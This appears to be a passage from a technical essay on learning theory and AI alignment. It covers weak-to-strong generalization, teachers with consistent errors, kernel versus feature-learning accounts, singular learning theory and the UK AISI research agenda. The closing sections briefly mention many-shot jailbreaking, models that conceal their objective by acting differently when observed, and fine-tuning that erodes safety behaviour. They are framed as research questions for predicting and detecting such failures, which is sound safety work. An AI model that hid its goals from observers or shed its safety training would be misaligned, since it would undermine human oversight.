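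The teacher in these proofs has unlimited data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave both models finite data and a ridge penalty, and asked how fast each model's error falls as the teacher gets more correct labels. If the kernel's k-th eigenvalue is 1/k² and the target's k-th coefficient is k^−2.5, the best possible error falls as n^−0.8 with n labels. A student can achieve this rate even when its teacher is so badly tuned that the teacher's own error doesn't fall as n grows. A well-tuned teacher achieves the rate without a student. In the kernel limit, where both models have very many features, the student improves the rate only by removing noise that the teacher had fitted. With finitely many features, a wider student can sometimes also reduce the teacher's average error.

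Early stopping is only one way to remove such noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression with neither early stopping nor a penalty. Their student beats its teacher when the number of teacher-labelled inputs is in an intermediate range. With too few inputs it gets too little signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise.

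### A student that learns what its teacher cannot

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves the effect for a student with a trained hidden layer. Each input has three patches, two with signals about the label and one with noise. An easy signal is always the same for a given label. A hard signal appears with a random sign, so a linear teacher cannot use it. The teacher is nearly always right on inputs with an easy signal, including those that also contain a hard one, but does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student, a two-layer ReLU network, also learns the hard signal from the inputs that contain both kinds, because the easy signal lets the teacher label them correctly.

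In a simulation where 30% of inputs had only hard signals, the teacher's overall accuracy was 85.1%, about what it would get by guessing only on those inputs. A student trained on 75 teacher-labelled inputs did about as well as its teacher, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000, the student's accuracy was almost perfect early in training and then declined. Oh and colleagues proved the early success but not the decline. On altered MNIST digits, the student's largest average gain over the teacher was 2.4 percentage points.

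To see how much of this depends on feature learning, we can give a fixed-feature student both signals in advance. Let one feature equal the label where an easy signal is present and zero elsewhere, and let a second feature do the same for the hard signal. With weights a and b, the student minimises

p_e(1 − a)² + p_b(1 − a − b)² + p_h·b²,

where p_e, p_b and p_h are the shares of inputs with easy signals, both kinds and hard signals only. For the shares in the simulation (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3), gradient descent from zero raises b to about 0.18 and then lets it sink back towards zero, because the easy feature alone explains every label that is not a guess. While b is clearly positive, the student is right on inputs where its teacher guesses.

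Models with fixed features therefore also learn from mixed inputs, benefit from early stopping and get worse with overtraining. However, the regression is given the hard feature, while Oh and colleagues prove how a network learns it. The quadratic limit has no counterpart in their setting, where the student's error rate can approach zero while the teacher's stays near p_h/2, though these are misclassification rates, not squared errors.

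A student may also have learned the hard feature in pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that after one gradient step on the teacher's labels, a network can learn an easy direction and keep a hard one that its teacher never learned. They note that too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which also treats the effect as eliciting pretrained knowledge, describes a similar risk in the output layer, where refitting to the teacher's labels by ridge regression drives the weights on features irrelevant to those labels towards zero. The paper suggests penalising departures from the initial output weights. A student could lose a safe behaviour from pretraining in the same way if that behaviour was irrelevant to the supervisor's labels.

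### When the teacher is consistently wrong

The teachers so far have made errors that look random to the student. They fitted noise, spread small errors over many modes, or guessed. Human supervisors also make consistent errors, such as preferring answers that sound confident.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) do not assume that errors average out. They consider a student that copies the part of its labels it can represent and discards the rest. Its squared error is A + ‖Pe‖², where A is its error after training on correct labels and Pe is the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. A richer student has a smaller A but can also represent more of its teacher's mistakes. In two examples, the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The examples differ only in whether the student can represent the larger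 error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, where the student damps the teacher's noise but the teacher's blind spots limit the student's performance.

The wolf classifier is an extreme example of this. One correctly labelled photograph of a husky in snow was enough to make the two-weight regression ignore the snow. If a teacher that relies on snow labels the same photograph "wolf", the second equation becomes −w₁ + s·w₂ = 1. The only solution is then (0, 1/s), so the student ignores the animal.

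Early stopping can even introduce an error that the teacher does not make. Suppose animal and snow are uncorrelated in the student's photographs, and the teacher outputs 0.7 times the animal (±1) plus 0.3 times the snow (±1). This teacher classifies every photograph correctly. A linear student copies the animal part at rate 1 and the snow part at rate s², so at s = 3 it has copied nearly all of the snow part before half of the animal part. If training stops before about t = 0.55, the student classifies a husky in snow as a wolf. Early stopping helps when the teacher's errors lie in modes with smaller eigenvalues than the target's, but a spurious feature often has a large eigenvalue.

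Consistent errors also undermine the regression version of Oh and colleagues' mechanism. If the teacher mislabelled every hard-only input instead of guessing, b would never rise above zero for the shares used earlier. It would end at −0.64, and the student would get the hard-only inputs wrong too. Even an initial rise in b requires more mixed inputs than hard-only ones.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, treat fine-tuning as regression in the kernel regime and let the share of minority examples differ between the teacher's data and the student's. When the shares are equal, the student always outperforms its teacher if it has enough teacher-labelled examples. When they differ, the student may not outperform the teacher no matter how many examples it has, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. Experiments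 on Waterbirds and other image datasets supported this, and retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved its performance. But both models in the theory can represent the correct function exactly, and the teacher makes errors only because its training sample is finite and noisy. These errors average to zero across such samples, so the theory does not cover a supervisor that is systematically wrong.

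Adding more supervisors does not solve the problem if they share the misconception. Li and Cai proved that disagreements between supervisors carry no information about an error they all share. Without further assumptions, even unlimited unlabelled data is not enough to tell whether the student will outperform its teacher. Some correct labels are necessary, but deciding how much to trust each of m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is.

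These formulas require the student's output to be linear in its labels, so they don't cover ordinary nonlinear fine-tuning. The warning probably applies beyond the linear case, because a consistent error is a pattern in the training data, and a network that can learn new features should be better at finding it than one that cannot.

### Do tangent-kernel models learn features?

Other alignment arguments concern which functions training favours. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, have disagreed about whether tangent-kernel models can settle this question, given that these models seem unable to learn features. Part of the disagreement is about what a feature is.

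The critics use "feature" to mean whatever an individual hidden unit responds to, such as a curve, a piece of grammar or a cat. These responses stay fixed in the infinite-width limit, so a cat detector would have to exist in the random initial network. The critics add that pretraining such a network could do very little except move the starting point of the next regression. This helps only if the new labels depend on the inputs in much the same way as the old ones, and it would hurt if the new labels had the opposite sign.

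Defenders of the kernel view reply that a feature can be a weighted combination of units, and that some combinations do change. Each side is right about the kind of feature it means. Suppose a hidden layer has N units with activations of order 1, and training changes each activation by about 1/√N. Take a combination with weights of size 1/√N. If the signs of the weights match the signs of the changes, as they do for the network's output, the N contributions of 1/N add up to a change of order 1, about as large as the combination's own value. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a change of only about 1/√N.

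Transfer to a new task, though, depends on the kernel. Each kernel entry is an average over all the units, and the change in that average vanishes as N grows. The second task therefore starts with the same measure of similarity as the first. The critics are right that a fixed kernel cannot explain why pretraining helps so much, whichever sense of "feature" we adopt.

Large random networks contain subnetworks that perform as well as trained networks, but this does not show that useful detectors are present among the random features from the start. Selecting a subnetwork means cutting connections inside the hidden layers, which changes what the remaining units respond to, and a regression on fixed features cannot do that.

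### A kernel as a description of the prior

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022) argues that kernel results are useful for alignment anyway. It begins with the CoinRun agent, whose behaviour after the coin was moved depended on the network's prior, meaning its bias towards some functions over others before training. The length of a function's shortest program is a poor guide to this prior, because parity has a very short program but is hard for networks to learn.

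The tangent kernel provides an explicit prior, a Gaussian distribution over functions with the kernel as its covariance. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a list of labels y is

−½yᵀK⁻¹y = −½Σᵢ(vᵢ·y)²/ηᵢ,

where vᵢ and ηᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K. Labels that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are more probable. To predict the answer to a new input, we can add it to the list, try different labels for it and keep the most probable. This gives the same answer as kernel regression, which for the husky in snow at s = 3 is 0.8.

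The post admits that this has taught us little about alignment so far. In its small example, most eigenfunctions looked like sine waves, and nobody knows how to use them to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive. Some simple checks also failed. For a three-layer network fitted to five points, the calculation favoured a value near 3 where the trained network had only a slight bump, and elsewhere it predicted a bump in the wrong direction. The post gives a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code as possible explanations. Since the most probable label must equal the regression's prediction, the mismatch means either that the network was outside the kernel regime or that the calculation was wrong.

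In the comments, one of the writers argued that a theory of generalisation need not explain feature learning, because a Bayesian learner just multiplies a prior by a likelihood. A prior that led to the same outputs as a trained network would be a useful account of generalisation whatever the hidden units did. A critic replied that any such prior would probably have to account for feature learning implicitly, because feature learning is part of what makes networks work.

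The argument is sound for priors in general but fails for a Gaussian prior with a fixed kernel. After P examples, a kernel learner's prediction is a weighted sum of P similarity functions. If there are D possible targets, uncorrelated with each other and each with mean square 1, such a sum can capture at most a fraction P/D of a target on average, whichever kernel we choose. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 products of two inputs, so after 495 examples the average error is still at least 90%. When there are many inputs, a trained two-layer network needs far fewer examples to learn any one of these products, as Glasgow's XOR result shows. No kernel chosen before seeing the labels can match that on every product, so a prior that did would have to be non-Gaussian.

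Participants also disputed whether the kernel's prior counts as a simplicity prior. To count as one, functions that occupy a large volume of weight settings would have to be simple, and all simple functions would have to occupy a large volume. The proofs that participants discussed establish only the first condition, and parity is evidence against the second.

### Singular learning theory as an alternative

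Some alignment researchers prefer to start from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate parameters. A parameter setting is degenerate if the weights can move in some direction with little or no effect on the model's outputs. Deep networks have many such directions, and the theory relates them to the solutions that Bayesian learning favours.

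The central quantity is the learning coefficient. Around a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the learning coefficient is that power. Suppose the loss near one solution is w² and near another is w⁴. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the weight can move by 0.01 around the first solution and by 0.1 around the second. For ε = 10⁻⁸, it can move by 0.0001 and 0.01, so the second solution's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. As data accumulate, only settings with very small excess loss remain plausible, and the learner increasingly favours the more degenerate solution, which here is the second.

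This mechanism cannot favour one exact fit over another when the features are fixed, because under squared error all exact fits are equally stable and so have the same learning coefficient. In the wolf regression, it would not favour a fit that uses the animal over one that uses the snow, and the outcome would depend on the size of the weights. Linearising a network removes the differences in degeneracy that singular learning theory uses to explain which solution the network learns.

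That is a good reason to expect more from singular learning theory than from kernels when a network's features change. In an encouraging experiment by Elliott and colleagues, a maze agent moved through increasingly complex policies in the order the theory predicted. But the theory also relies on an uncertain step, from a Bayesian learner to gradient descent. The learning coefficient ranks solutions but, unlike the kernel formula, does not give their outputs on new inputs, so someone has to list the candidate solutions before using it to predict a misgeneralisation.

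### What the UK AI Security Institute asks for

UK AISI's learning-theory agenda allows for both approaches. It suggests learning coefficients as one way to identify phases of training, and asks whether they can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change. It also asks which optimisers and architectures favour deceptive behaviour, and how much depends on the random initial weights.

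According to the agenda, most explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are stories told after the fact, such as that a model picked up a brittle shortcut. The agenda's goal is quantitative theories that could have predicted these failures. Its examples include the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot infer "B is A", and many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples in the prompt overcomes a model's safety training. One proposed step towards such theories is to find the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable generalisation.

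The wolf regression is one such setting, and we can calculate the probability. If training starts from independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ instead of from zero, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting weights. The output for a husky in snow is therefore Gaussian, with mean (s² − 1)/(s² + 1) and standard deviation 2sσ/√(1 + s²). Failure is more likely than not whenever s is greater than 1. At s = 3, the probability of failure is 66% for σ = 1, 80% for σ = 0.5 and over 99.99% for σ = 0.1.

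This calculation works only with fixed features, because otherwise the final output is not a linear function of the initial weights. Transformers have no such formula, but Ma and colleagues' parity task, on which their default transformers got every unseen input wrong, is a toy setting with the same property.

Another request is for an upper bound on how quickly models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning. The kernel regime gives a simple one. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance r, the output on a safety prompt x changes by at most r‖∇f(x)‖, where the gradient is taken before fine-tuning. Outside that regime, the gradient can grow and the bound can fail. A tighter bound would use the similarity between the prompt's gradient and the gradients of the fine-tuning examples. Such similarities can also change, as they did when Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned a model on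 insecure code.

Some of the agenda's questions cannot be studied with any fixed kernel. One is whether networks have critical periods, when early training has effects that later training cannot undo. A fixed-feature learner under squared error has none, because once it has fitted the whole dataset it reaches the same minimum-norm solution whichever examples it saw first. Another is how to detect a model that conceals its objective. Such a model has to behave differently when it is being observed, and a kernel learner can do that only if its fixed measure of similarity already separates observed from unobserved situations.
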